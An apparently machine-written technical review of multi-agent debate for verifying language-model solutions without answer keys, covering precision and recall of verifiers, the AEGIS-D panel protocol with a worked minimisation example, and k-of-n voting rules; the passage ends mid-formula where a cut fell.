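# Multi-agent debate for verifying model-generated solutions without reference answers

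## The problem of checking a solution when no answer key exists

Multi-agent debate is a family of methods in which several language models exchange arguments about a question before the system returns a result. One use is to verify a candidate solution, which is a proposed solution to a problem, such as a number, a program or a proof, with or without the reasoning behind it. A debate verifier is a system in which several model agents assess the candidate solution, respond to one another's arguments and return a verdict on whether it is correct. It has to do this without a reference answer, which is a known correct answer to compare the candidate solution with.

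When a reference answer exists, checking a solution mostly means comparing the two. If the answer is a number such as 42, a few lines of code can do this. Without a reference answer, the checker has to judge whether the mathematics, history or code in the solution is correct.

### Where reference answers run out

New problems are the simplest case of a missing answer key. Test-makers need them because old ones leak into the data that models train on, and someone has to work out each answer. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, call reliable labels the central bottleneck in renewing a test, since competition-level problems are expensive to write and check by hand. They had a language model make existing problems harder and write programs to compute the new answers. Experts who audited 2,299 of the results rejected about a quarter at first inspection.

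Large training sets have the same problem. A question scraped from a web forum may have no answer or a wrong one, and a model that writes its own practice problems usually writes the solutions too, which can contain mistakes. *UQ* (Nie, Liu et al., 2025) started from roughly three million unanswered questions on the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites and kept 500 hard ones, on subjects from physics to mythology. Because these questions had no posted answers, there was nothing to grade a model against.

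Research problems usually have no answer key. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Such errors are easy to confirm once someone points them out, but finding them in 722 papers takes a great deal of expert time. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that research-level mathematics by models is now limited more by this expert time than by a shortage of plausible attempts.

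In the remaining case, the one that worries people in AI safety, the task is too hard for the checker. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give the example of the board game Go in *AI safety via debate*. A person can't tell whether a superhuman program's move is good without being roughly as strong as the program, and more hours of study may not help.

### Final answers, reasoning and proofs

Checking a solution can mean checking whether the final answer is correct or whether the reasoning that leads to it is valid. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is the correct value, but the step is invalid. This solution passes a check of the final answer but should fail a check of the reasoning.

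When Son and colleagues assembled model-written solutions to research-level problems, human reviewers checked each one twice, first comparing the final answer with the expert's and then reading the derivation. The correct answer to one problem is 11,504. A model-written solution correctly reduces the problem to counting certain objects, but then counts a different kind of object and gets 170. Most of the reasoning is sound, so a reader who only skims the solution could easily accept it.

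A proof problem often has no final answer to compare, because the theorem is given and only the argument is in dispute. A verifier that checks answers and one that checks proofs can disagree about the same candidate solution, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which task it measures.

Some checking needs no judgment from a language model. Programmers use unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected ones. A failed test is strong evidence of a fault. A pass shows only that the program works on the inputs tested, and someone has to supply the expected outputs. The audit by Cheng and colleagues found related faults in programs that had run without raising an error. Some mishandled a boundary between integers and fractions, and others computed a single answer to a question with two possible readings. Running the code again would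 not have exposed the ambiguous wording, because the code was doing what its writer intended.

Formal proof checkers go much further. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that software has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular checker among mathematicians. Until recently, people had to translate proofs into formal language by hand, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, AI took over the translation. Anthropic's system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use on their own papers.

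For much of mathematics, a proof checker can now check a solution better than any panel of models could. But it only checks the proof of a formal statement, and someone still has to check that the statement matches the claim in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows how a formal statement can fail to match, using a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version says that aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. A Lean expert spots this at once, but other statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions that perhaps nobody has read carefully.

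The OpenAI manuscripts show the gap in practice. More than half came with no Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that did have code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from partway through the paper, though OpenAI never said otherwise. Outside mathematics and software, there is usually no formal statement to write down, so a proof checker can't help with a question such as which half-remembered novel a forum user is describing.

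Verification by language models is useful in the remaining cases: when nobody has formalized an argument, when nobody can formalize a question, and when someone needs to check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant.

### Two kinds of error

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines a verifier as a language model that takes a problem and a solution and returns 0 or 1. With only two possible outputs, there are only two ways to be wrong. A false acceptance is a wrong solution that the verifier judges correct. A false rejection is a correct solution that it judges wrong or declines to accept. Suppose a verifier examines 100 candidate solutions, of which 40 are correct (the counts are invented):

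| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong solutions | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, here 30 out of 36, or 83%. Recall is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, 30 out of 40, or 75%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 84%.

Precision depends heavily on what fraction of the candidates are correct. Suppose the same verifier, with the same error rates, checks 1,000 solutions to much harder problems, and only 40 are correct. It still accepts three quarters of the correct solutions, which is 30, but it also accepts a tenth of the 960 wrong ones, which is 96. Precision falls from 83% to 24%. People most want a verifier for hard problems, where even a small rate of false acceptance can let through far more wrong solutions than correct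 ones.

The two errors also have different consequences. Cheng and colleagues point out that when accepted solutions go into a dataset, a false acceptance adds a wrong label, while a false rejection only makes the dataset smaller. Nie and colleagues also put precision first. Hard questions can look easy, so models tend to produce and approve promising but wrong answers, and each one that gets through takes up an expert's time. Someone searching for the single correct proof among a thousand attempts might well tolerate false acceptances to avoid rejecting it.

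Counting a verifier's errors requires the reference answers that the verifier is meant to work without. Researchers therefore test verifiers on problems with known answers, without showing them those answers. Nie and colleagues used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions. They also tested the same verifiers on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers and found similar patterns of accuracy. This is some evidence that the results carry over to unsolved questions, though 30 questions is a small sample.

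### The single judge and the majority vote

The verifier that takes the least compute is a single judge, a model that reads the problem and the candidate solution and is asked once whether the solution is correct. Nearly every study of debate uses it as the baseline. The judge typically writes a short critique before its verdict, and some versions return a score instead of a yes or no. Son and colleagues, for instance, ask for a whole number from 1 to 10.

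On hard problems, a single judge can be almost useless. Nie and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, judge 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Their published percentages imply that 65 of the answers were correct and that Claude accepted 445, including 59 of the correct ones. Its precision was 13.3%, compared with 13.0% for accepting every answer. OpenAI's o3 did better, at 20.7%. Accuracy is a poor measure on such a set because rejecting all 500 answers would have been 87% accurate, higher than any method in the study's main comparison, without identifying any correct answers.

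The judges also overrated answers from their own model and from other models by the same developer, and Claude overrated answers from every model. Son and colleagues add that a confident style and appeals to authority can sway a model acting as judge. Today's models are far stronger than those of 2025, so the exact percentages are out of date, but it is still worth testing any new judge for the same weaknesses.

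A natural next step is repeated sampling, in which the same model judges the same candidate several times, with some randomness in how it generates text, and the system returns the majority verdict. This had limited benefit. With a better-worded prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's precision was 14.5% with five votes and 14.9% with one. For o3, voting raised precision from 22.0% to 25.9%. Voting removes mistakes that vary from sample to sample, but not mistakes the model makes nearly every time.

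In this literature, "majority vote" can mean a vote on verdicts or a vote on final answers. In the second kind, a model solves the problem many times and the system returns the most common final answer. This requires answers that a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two valid proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common, so Son and colleagues left this kind of voting out of their study of research problems. A vote on verdicts works for proofs as well as numbers because every verdict is yes or no.

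### Two traditions called debate

Votes let models disagree without ever learning why. Debate lets them read each other's reasons, and researchers arrived at it from two directions.

Irving and colleagues proposed judged debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated to judge directly. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two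 weeks. The judge has to understand enough to settle this last point, but doesn't need a list of every consideration about Alaska and Bali. The proposal is mainly a training method, and agents trained through debate can later answer questions without one.

Panel debate was developed for a different problem, getting better answers from existing models. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which several copies of a model answer a question separately, then repeatedly read each other's responses and update their own. There is no judge and no winner. One example asks for the number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answers 225 and the other answers 595, which is correct. After reading the other's response, the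 first agent changes its answer to 560, which is still wrong, and a round later it agrees on 595. On grade-school mathematics problems, the ChatGPT-based model of the time scored 77% alone, 81% with a majority vote among copies and 85% with debate.

Later work mixed the two. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Some researchers require the agents to reach a common answer, some don't, and some put a judge in charge of a debate among models. A result about "debate" may therefore concern any of several different systems. Here, "judged debate" means a separate judge alone gives the verdict, and "panel debate" means the verdict combines the debaters' own assessments.

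In this report, a verifier receives a finished solution that it did not produce and can only accept or reject it. Neither original debate proposal works this way. In Du and colleagues' method, the agents produce an answer together and may end on one that none of them held at the start. Either form of debate can still be used for verification. Two debaters can argue before a judge over whether the solution is correct, or a panel of agents can examine it and pool their assessments. Cheng and colleagues built such a panel from five agents running on one model, and it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected fewer solutions than a single judge.

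People often assume that verifying a solution is easier than producing one, since one can recognize a good argument without being able to invent it. Nie and colleagues offer some evidence for this, finding that as models improved, their accuracy as judges rose faster than their accuracy as solvers. Weaker evidence from the same work is that o3 answered about 20% of the exam questions correctly but was right 65% of the time when judging other models' answers. These figures are hard to compare because an exam question has countless possible wrong answers and a verdict has only one. Also, so few of the answers were correct that rejecting all of them would have beaten 65%.

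A verifier has an advantage over a panel that must produce an answer, because it can reject a solution without knowing the right one. One false step is enough to reject a proof, even when none of the debaters could prove the theorem. A verifier can also reject every candidate, which will often be the correct response when no one has solved the problem.

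## A debate verifier step by step

*When Wrong Answers Look Right* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference) introduces AEGIS-D, a debate verifier for competition mathematics. In its panel debate, five agents examine a candidate answer separately, exchange arguments for up to five rounds and record their assessments. The system counts these assessments to reach a verdict.

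Two of its authors also worked on VeRA, the project that generates harder test problems with computed answers. In Appendix J of the VeRA paper, Cheng and colleagues describe the debate protocol and report the results of each run. They were interested in debate because VeRA already uses a model, GPT-5, to screen the answers that its programs compute. GPT-5 receives the original problem's solution, the harder problem and a proposed answer, and judges five times whether the answer is right. Two of the five trials use the computed answer, which GPT-5 should accept, and three use a slightly altered one, which it should reject. The problem passes if at least four judgments are as expected. Cheng and colleagues suggest debate as a natural upgrade for this judge, though they tested it separately from the rest of VeRA.

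### A wrong answer with correct steps

An invented example, far easier than the problems AEGIS-D is meant for, helps to show how the system works. The task is to find the smallest value of x² + 16/x when x is at least 3. The candidate answer is 12, with this argument:

- Split 16/x into two equal parts, so that the expression becomes x² + 8/x + 8/x.
- Apply the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM–GM). For three positive numbers, it states that the sum is at least three times the cube root of the product.
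- Here the product is x² · (8/x) · (8/x) = 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. The sum is therefore at least 3 · 4 = 12.

All three steps are correct, and the expression never falls below 12. But 12 is the minimum only if the expression reaches it. The two sides of AM–GM are equal only when all the numbers are equal, which requires x² = 8/x, so x³ = 8 and x = 2. This is outside the permitted range. The expression increases from x = 3 upwards, so its minimum is at x = 3, where it equals 9 + 16/3 = 43/3, or about 14.3.

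A reader who checks the solution line by line could easily approve it, because the mistake is in the unstated step from "never below 12" to "the minimum is 12".

### Five roles

AEGIS-D gives each of its five agents a different check. The first checks algebraic and formal consistency, such as whether each line follows from the one before. The second checks whether the conditions of each theorem used are met. The third solves the problem again independently and compares results. The fourth checks the edges of the permitted range and whether a claimed maximum or minimum actually occurs. The fifth checks the answer numerically or symbolically, for instance by putting values into a formula.

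Appendix J lists these roles but not their instructions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) provides an example from another system, in which a critic attacks a solution proposed by a lead agent. The critic is told to find the weak point, demand proof that each step is valid, and try edge cases such as x = 0 or a zero denominator. It is also forbidden to reply merely that the solution looks correct, make up mathematical errors, or give its own answer. That critic has the broad task of attacking the solution, while AEGIS-D divides the work by type of check.

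Dividing the checks between agents matters in this example because the algebra is correct. An agent that checks only the algebra will find nothing wrong, however carefully it works. An agent told to check the boundaries will probably ask where the minimum occurs, and that question exposes the mistake.

### What each agent does alone

Before the exchange begins, each agent works through the candidate privately in five steps. It restates the claim, lists ways the claim could fail, checks the claim independently, considers the strongest opposing argument and records an assessment.

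The boundary agent might handle the example by first splitting the claim into two parts: the expression is at least 12 for every x ≥ 3, and it equals 12 for some x ≥ 3. The AM–GM argument proves only the first part. The agent then lists ways the answer could fail, including a minimum at the edge of the range and an equality condition that no permitted x satisfies. To check the equality condition, it solves x² = 8/x and gets x = 2, which is outside the range. It also considers the best argument against its objection, that AM–GM is a valid theorem and rules out anything below 12. This is true, but it doesn't show that the expression ever equals 12 on this range. The agent records that the evidence refutes the answer.

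An agent can record one of three assessments: the evidence supports the answer, the evidence refutes it, or the reasoning is insufficient but not refuted. If the only options were "correct" and "incorrect", an agent that couldn't finish its check would have to guess. Cheng and colleagues explain that the third option prevents uncertainty alone from counting as proof that an answer is wrong.

After the private analysis, the five assessments might look like this (again an illustration):

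| Role | Finding | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic and formal consistency | The split is valid and the product is 64 | Supported |
| Theorem applicability | All three terms are positive, so AM–GM applies, but the agent has not checked when equality holds | Insufficient |
| Independent resolution | The derivative, 2x − 16/x², is positive for all x > 2, so the minimum is at x = 3 | Refuted |
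| Boundary and optimality checking | Equality needs x = 2, outside the range | Refuted |
| Numerical or symbolic cross-checking | At x = 3, 4 and 5 the values are 14.3, 20 and 28.2, but three points don't cover the range | Insufficient |

Only the algebra agent is wrong about the answer. Its calculations are correct, but it concludes more from them than they prove.

### What the agents exchange

In each round of debate, an agent receives the current vote tally, a summary of unresolved disagreements, messages from other agents addressed to it, and challenges from a scheduler, a component that generates questions for the agents. The agent then has to answer an opposing claim and perform a new concrete check. It can't just repeat its earlier opinion or side with the majority.

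In the example, the boundary agent might ask the algebra agent for a value of x, at least 3, that makes the expression equal 12. The algebra agent sets x² + 16/x = 12 and multiplies by x, which gives x³ − 12x + 16 = 0. The left side factors as (x − 2)²(x + 4), so the only solutions are 2 and −4. Neither is at least 3, so the agent changes its assessment to "refuted".

The theorem agent, challenged on the same point, looks up the equality condition and reaches the same conclusion. The cross-checking agent still has to account for the values between its three numbers. It subtracts 43/3 from the expression and factors the result as (x − 3)(x + 3 − 16/(3x)). When x is at least 3, the first factor is zero or positive, and the second is positive because x + 3 is at least 6 and 16/(3x) is less than 2. The expression is therefore never smaller than 43/3 in the range, and this agent also records a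 refutation.

Agents receive summaries of earlier assessments instead of full transcripts, with each agent's rationale limited to 400 characters, or around 60 or 70 words of English. The objection in the example, that equality needs x = 2 while the problem requires x ≥ 3, fits easily, but a combinatorics argument with a dozen cases would not. Short summaries keep the material readable over several rounds, but they may drop the step on which two agents disagree.

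A unanimous vote can end the debate early, but only after two full rounds, so agents that agree immediately still have to answer an objection and check again. In the example, all five agents consider the answer 12 refuted after the second round, so the debate stops and the system rejects it.

If the debate doesn't end early, it continues to the fifth round. The system can accept an answer only if at least three of the five agents explicitly assess it as supported. Sun and colleagues call this evidence threshold "assessment gating", and they stress that a failure to refute the answer is not enough. For example, if two agents support an answer, none refutes it and three find the reasoning insufficient, the system rejects it.

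The two kinds of negative assessment have the same effect on the final count because neither adds to the support. During the debate, however, a refutation gives the other agents a specific claim to answer, while an assessment of "insufficient" points to a check that someone still has to do.

### The test

Cheng and colleagues report results on 195 candidate answers to 58 problems in combinatorics, number theory and algebra. Sun and colleagues put the problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, its US counterpart and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Each problem has one correct candidate, checked by hand, and two or three wrong ones, for a total of 137 wrong candidates.

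The baseline was a single GPT-5.2 judge. The debate agents used the same model, and both systems ran it at low reasoning effort, which limits how much it reasons before answering. Each system evaluated the whole set three times.

| Run | False acceptances | False rejections | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Problems fully classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge 1 | 25 | 28 | 54.5% | 51.7% | 72.8% | 18 |
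| Single judge 2 | 23 | 30 | 54.9% | 48.3% | 72.8% | 18 |
| Single judge 3 | 26 | 25 | 55.9% | 56.9% | 73.8% | 22 |
| **Single judge, mean** | 24.7 | 27.7 | 55.1% | 52.3% | 73.2% | 19.3 |
| Debate 1 | 4 | 21 | 90.2% | 63.8% | 87.2% | 34 |
| Debate 2 | 3 | 22 | 92.3% | 62.1% | 87.2% | 34 |
| Debate 3 | 2 | 20 | 95.0% | 65.5% | 88.7% | 36 |
| **Debate, mean** | 3.0 | 21.0 | 92.5% | 63.8% | 87.7% | 34.7 |

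On average, the single judge accepted 55 answers, of which about 30 were correct. Debate accepted 40, of which 37 were correct, so it accepted more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones.

The single judge's accuracy of 73% is only slightly better than the 70% a program would have scored by rejecting everything, because 137 of the 195 candidates were wrong. Accepting everything would have given a precision of 30%. The single judge did better than that, but almost half of the answers it accepted were wrong. Debate's 92.5% also depends on this mix of candidates.

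The last column counts problems for which a system accepted the correct answer and rejected all the wrong ones, which is harder than judging one candidate. In its first run, the single judge accepted the correct answer to 30 problems but rejected all the wrong ones for only 18 of them. For the other 12, it must have accepted a wrong answer as well, although the two answers contradict each other. The same happened with 10 problems in the second run and 11 in the third, but with only two or three per run under debate. Most of debate's other failures on this measure came from rejecting the correct answer.

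The two systems differ much more from each other than either does between runs. The worst debate run had four false acceptances, and the best single-judge run had 23. But repeating the test on the same problems doesn't show how the system would do on other problems, and 58 is a small number. For 37 correct answers out of 40, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) is about 80% to 97%. Even this range is somewhat optimistic, because it treats the accepted answers as a random sample of independent cases.

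The test also measures only whether the system can recognize a correct answer. Sun and colleagues want the reasoning in mathematical data to be reliable too, but a precision of 92.5% on answers does not guarantee that 92.5% of the accompanying arguments are valid.

### Where the improvement comes from

Debate used far more computation than the single judge. With five agents and up to five rounds, it made up to 25 model calls per candidate instead of one, or up to 4,875 calls for all 195 candidates. Early stopping reduces the total, but two rounds still take ten calls per candidate. Cheng and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to the full system, including its extra computation, rather than to the exchange of arguments alone.

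A fairer baseline would combine repeated judgments by the same model, using a similar number of calls. Sun and colleagues address this with a two-by-two ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces two features of a system, in all four combinations, to find out what each contributes. They conclude that the evidence threshold and the different roles account for most of the fall in false acceptances that remains after allowing for repeated verification. Their abstract doesn't give figures for the four combinations or for how much of the total improvement comes from repetition.

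Neither of these two features requires a debate, since five agents could carry out different checks and submit assessments to a threshold without reading one another's arguments. The reported ablation therefore supports AEGIS-D's design more strongly than it supports the claim that exchanging arguments helps.

A stricter standard of acceptance can't be the whole explanation either. If the single judge demanded more evidence, it would accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones, and in this test both kinds of error fell. The larger system must have been better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, whether because of the additional attempts, the different checks, the exchange or a combination.

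*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studies panels that decide whether supplied evidence supports a claim. It separates "evidence expansion", in which a later round adds new evidence or a new independent inference, from "recalibration", in which agents interpret the same evidence by a different standard. AEGIS-D requires a new concrete check each round to encourage evidence expansion. In mathematics, an agent can produce new evidence by calculating, without any outside source. When the algebra agent in the example solved the cubic equation, it found something that was in no agent's first analysis.

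### Five agents running on one model

Sun and colleagues call their five agents heterogeneous. The agents have different instructions, but they all run on GPT-5.2, so they share whatever that model learned in training, including its misconceptions. *More Debate, Same Evidence* calls its own panel of three agents "homogeneous" because they run on a single model, even though they have different roles.

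The two descriptions are compatible because roles have limited effects. According to *More Debate, Same Evidence*, agents that share a model can draw attention to details in the given material, offset biases that come from particular roles, and average out some of the randomness in generated text. They can't gain independent knowledge by talking to one another. If GPT-5.2 has learned a theorem without one of its conditions, the agent checking whether theorems apply may well approve a bad use of it, and the other four may agree. This would be a case of correlated errors, where agents tend to be wrong on the same items.

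Different instructions are most likely to help when the model can recognise the mistake but doesn't always check the right place. In the minimisation problem, any model that can follow AM–GM can also interpret x ≥ 3, and the boundary role makes it check that constraint. Roles help much less when a solution depends on an idea that the model can't work with at all.

The single judge and the debate agents all ran on GPT-5.2 at the same effort, so a stronger model in the debate can't explain the result. *More Debate, Same Evidence* lacks this control. It cautions that the difference between its panel and its single agent doesn't isolate the effect of debate, because the panel used GPT-5.5 Chat and the single agent used GPT-5 mini.

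Appendix J used low reasoning effort and doesn't test whether a single judge that reasons for longer might close part of the gap with debate. Longer reasoning can help GPT-5.2 a great deal. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) gave the model 300 logic puzzles at several effort levels. At the highest level it solved 81 times as many as with no reasoning, although 35% of requests at that level failed before the model returned a response. This gain may not carry over to the judge, because solving puzzles is a different task from checking competition answers and low effort isn't the same as none. Debate might also improve if its agents used high effort.

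### Correct answers that the system rejected

False acceptances became rare, but debate still rejected an average of 21 of the 58 correct answers, or 36%. Cheng and colleagues found three causes: some of the hardest solutions were difficult to check, agents raised incorrect mathematical objections, and mixed evidence sometimes fell short of the threshold. They don't report how many rejections each caused.

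Checking is difficult because the system requires positive evidence that an answer is correct. An agent can reject a wrong answer by finding one failed condition, but to support a correct one, it has to establish that the whole argument works or solve the problem another way. A model at low effort may be unable to do this on a hard olympiad problem. Several agents will then report that the reasoning is insufficient, and the system will reject a correct answer even though none of them found an error in it.

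Incorrect objections are a different problem, because the agent believes it has found a mistake. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measured how often this happens in another setting. Its critics saw a geometry problem and a candidate value but none of the reasoning behind it, so they effectively had to solve the problem again. GPT-5.4's high-confidence refutations were right 78.4% of the time, and those of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini were right 80.4% of the time in a separate test. Both fell short of the project's 85% requirement. These rates don't carry over directly to AEGIS-D, where other agents can answer an objection, but even a strong model's confident refutations can be wrong about a fifth of the time.

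AEGIS-D may also encourage some of these objections. Its agents have to list possible failures, consider opposing arguments and respond to challenges, even when the answer is correct. This helps uncover hidden errors, but a model looking for a flaw in a correct solution will sometimes think it has found one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* instructs its critic not to make up errors, presumably for this reason. That instruction can discourage deliberate invention, but it won't stop an agent from misapplying a rule by mistake.

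The minimisation problem can also show how a correct answer fails verification. Suppose the candidate is now 43/3. The independent solver and the boundary agent both confirm it. The algebra agent agrees that the expression equals 43/3 at x = 3 but hasn't ruled out a smaller value elsewhere, so it reports insufficient reasoning. The numerical agent has tried several values and found nothing smaller, but also considers this insufficient.

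The theorem agent then calculates that the derivative at x = 3 is 38/9 and wrongly objects that it must be zero at a minimum. That rule applies only to points inside the range. At the edge, the expression can have its minimum while still rising, as it does here. If another agent explains this in a later round, the theorem agent may withdraw its objection and support the answer, which would bring the count to three. If nobody does and the assessments don't change, the panel ends with two agents supporting, one refuting and two undecided, and the system rejects 43/3 even though two agents have correctly verified it. With a threshold of two, the system would have accepted the answer, but wrong answers would also pass more easily.

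## Turning several assessments into one verdict

In the last example, the system rejected a correct answer that two agents had verified, because its rule required three. Different rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same assessments, so a debate verifier's reliability depends partly on how it combines the agents' assessments.

### Rules for counting votes

Most systems use a k-of-n rule, under which a panel of n agents accepts a candidate solution if at least k of them approve it. Unanimity sets k equal to n, a simple majority sets it just above half of n, and k = 1 lets any one agent get a solution accepted. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) takes these rules from work by the economists Sah and Stiglitz on how organizations screen proposals. A higher k rejects more bad proposals but also more good ones.

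A veto gives one agent more power than the others. Suppose a panel has three agents, including a sceptic that looks for faults, and a solution needs two approvals to be accepted. If one of the two must come from the sceptic, the sceptic has a veto. But if the system checks for two approvals first and stops when it finds them, the sceptic cannot block a solution that the other two approve.

Some systems can also abstain, for instance when the votes are split. If the goal is to filter a dataset, abstaining has the same effect as rejecting, because the solution is left out either way. Abstentions are more useful when an expert is available, since they show which solutions the expert should review.

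AEGIS-D uses an evidence threshold of three out of five, which resembles a simple majority. Because its agents can also be undecided, the rule must specify how to count those that are.

### "Supported" and "not refuted"

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that when a solution is wrong, each agent independently supports it 15% of the time, refutes it 40% of the time and finds the reasoning insufficient 45% of the time. When a solution is correct, the figures are 55%, 10% and 35%. Three rules applied to the same five agents give very different results:

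| Rule | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if at least three agents support it | 2.7% | 59% |
| Accept unless at least three agents refute it | 68% | 99% |
| Accept unless any agent refutes it | 7.8% | 59% |

The rule in the middle row accepts most wrong solutions because every unfinished check counts in the solution's favour. This gets worse as problems get harder. If no agent finishes any check, both "not refuted" rules accept everything, while the evidence threshold accepts nothing. Accepting nothing is usually the safer failure on hard problems, where most candidates are wrong.

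But the evidence threshold isn't always the best rule. If the agents refuted 80% of wrong solutions instead of 40%, and still refuted only 10% of correct ones, letting any agent veto a solution would admit 0.03% of wrong solutions and the same 59% of correct ones. The choice of rule depends on whether the agents are better at confirming correct solutions or at finding faults in wrong ones.

### Calculating the error rates of a k-of-n rule

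Suppose each of five judges approves a candidate with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the first three approve and the last two don't is p³(1 − p)². There are ten ways to choose which three judges approve, so the probability of exactly three approvals is 10p³(1 − p)². For n judges and exactly j approvals, it is C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges out of n. The panel accepts if there are k or more approvals, so its probability of accepting is the sum of these terms:

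P(accept) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

In the AEGIS-D test, the single judge accepted about 18% of wrong answers and 52% of correct ones. With five such judges and three approvals needed, the formula gives:

- Wrong answers: 10(0.18)³(0.82)² + 5(0.18)⁴(0.82) + (0.18)⁵ = 0.044, or 4.4%
- Correct answers: 10(0.52)³(0.48)² + 5(0.52)⁴(0.48) + (0.52)⁵ = 0.537, or 54%

The table repeats the calculation for every k. The precision column assumes the mix of candidates in that test, 58 correct and 137 wrong.

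| System | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge (measured) | 18% | 52% | 55% |
| 1 of 5 (calculated) | 63% | 97% | 40% |
| 2 of 5 (calculated) | 22% | 84% | 61% |
| 3 of 5 (calculated) | 4.4% | 54% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 (calculated) | 0.4% | 21% | 95% |
| 5 of 5 (calculated) | 0.02% | 4% | 99% |
| Debate (measured) | 2.2% | 64% | 92.5% |

If the five judges were independent, a majority vote would cut false acceptances from 18% to 4.4%, which is most of the fall seen with debate. Debate produced about three false acceptances per run, compared with the six predicted from voting, and accepted 37 correct answers, compared with a predicted 31. The gain in correct acceptances is harder to get from voting, because a majority vote adds little when each judge accepts only 52% of correct answers.

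The comparison can't show how much the exchange of arguments contributed. The 4.4% is calculated as if every wrong answer were equally likely to fool the judge, but some probably fool it almost every time. Each debate agent could also have been more or less accurate than the single judge because of its role and the repeated checks.

Five independent agents would match the debate results if each accepted 14% of wrong answers and 58% of correct ones, only a modest improvement on 18% and 52%. But if the agents tended to make the same mistakes, each would need to be more accurate than that to reach the same result. Cheng and colleagues report the panel's verdicts but not the accuracy of individual agents, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from better agents and how much from combining their verdicts.

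### Choosing the threshold

Raising the approval threshold from k to k + 1 changes the verdict only for candidates with exactly k approvals. Li and Hai show that the change is worthwhile if the wrong solutions among these candidates outweigh the correct ones, with each solution weighted by how serious it would be to misjudge it.

In the calculation above, about 19 correct answers and 5 wrong ones would get exactly three approvals. Raising the threshold from three approvals to four would therefore reject 3.5 correct answers for every wrong one it stopped, which is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than 3.5 times as harmful as a false rejection. Raising it from two to three would reject about 17 correct answers and stop 24 or 25 wrong ones, so three is the best threshold when both errors are equally harmful.

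Li and Hai tested this approach on votes from 28 language models. Choosing k according to how serious each of the two errors is cut the expected loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Accounting for correlated errors cut it by a further 3% of the original loss. To choose k this way, a developer needs some labelled cases and an estimate of how many candidates will be wrong.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

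The mathematical case for larger panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each is more likely to be wrong, that probability approaches zero.

A verifier has to meet this condition separately for wrong and correct solutions. The single judge in the AEGIS-D test correctly rejected 82% of wrong answers, so even a small panel of independent judges with that accuracy would do much better by majority vote. But the judge accepted only 52% of correct answers. At that rate, a majority of 101 independent judges would still accept only about 66% of correct answers, and at a rate of 48%, only about 34%.

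Even this may be too optimistic, because 52% is an average over problems. If a judge nearly always recognizes half of the correct answers and almost never recognizes the other half, more votes will rarely change the verdict on any answer, and the panel will still accept about half of the correct ones.

Larger panels also disagree more often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a panel of K independent advisers has at least two votes on each side. If each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the only other possibilities are unanimity and a single dissenter. Subtracting these from 1 gives:

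P(visible split) = 1 − pᴷ⁻¹(p + Kq) − qᴷ⁻¹(q + Kp)

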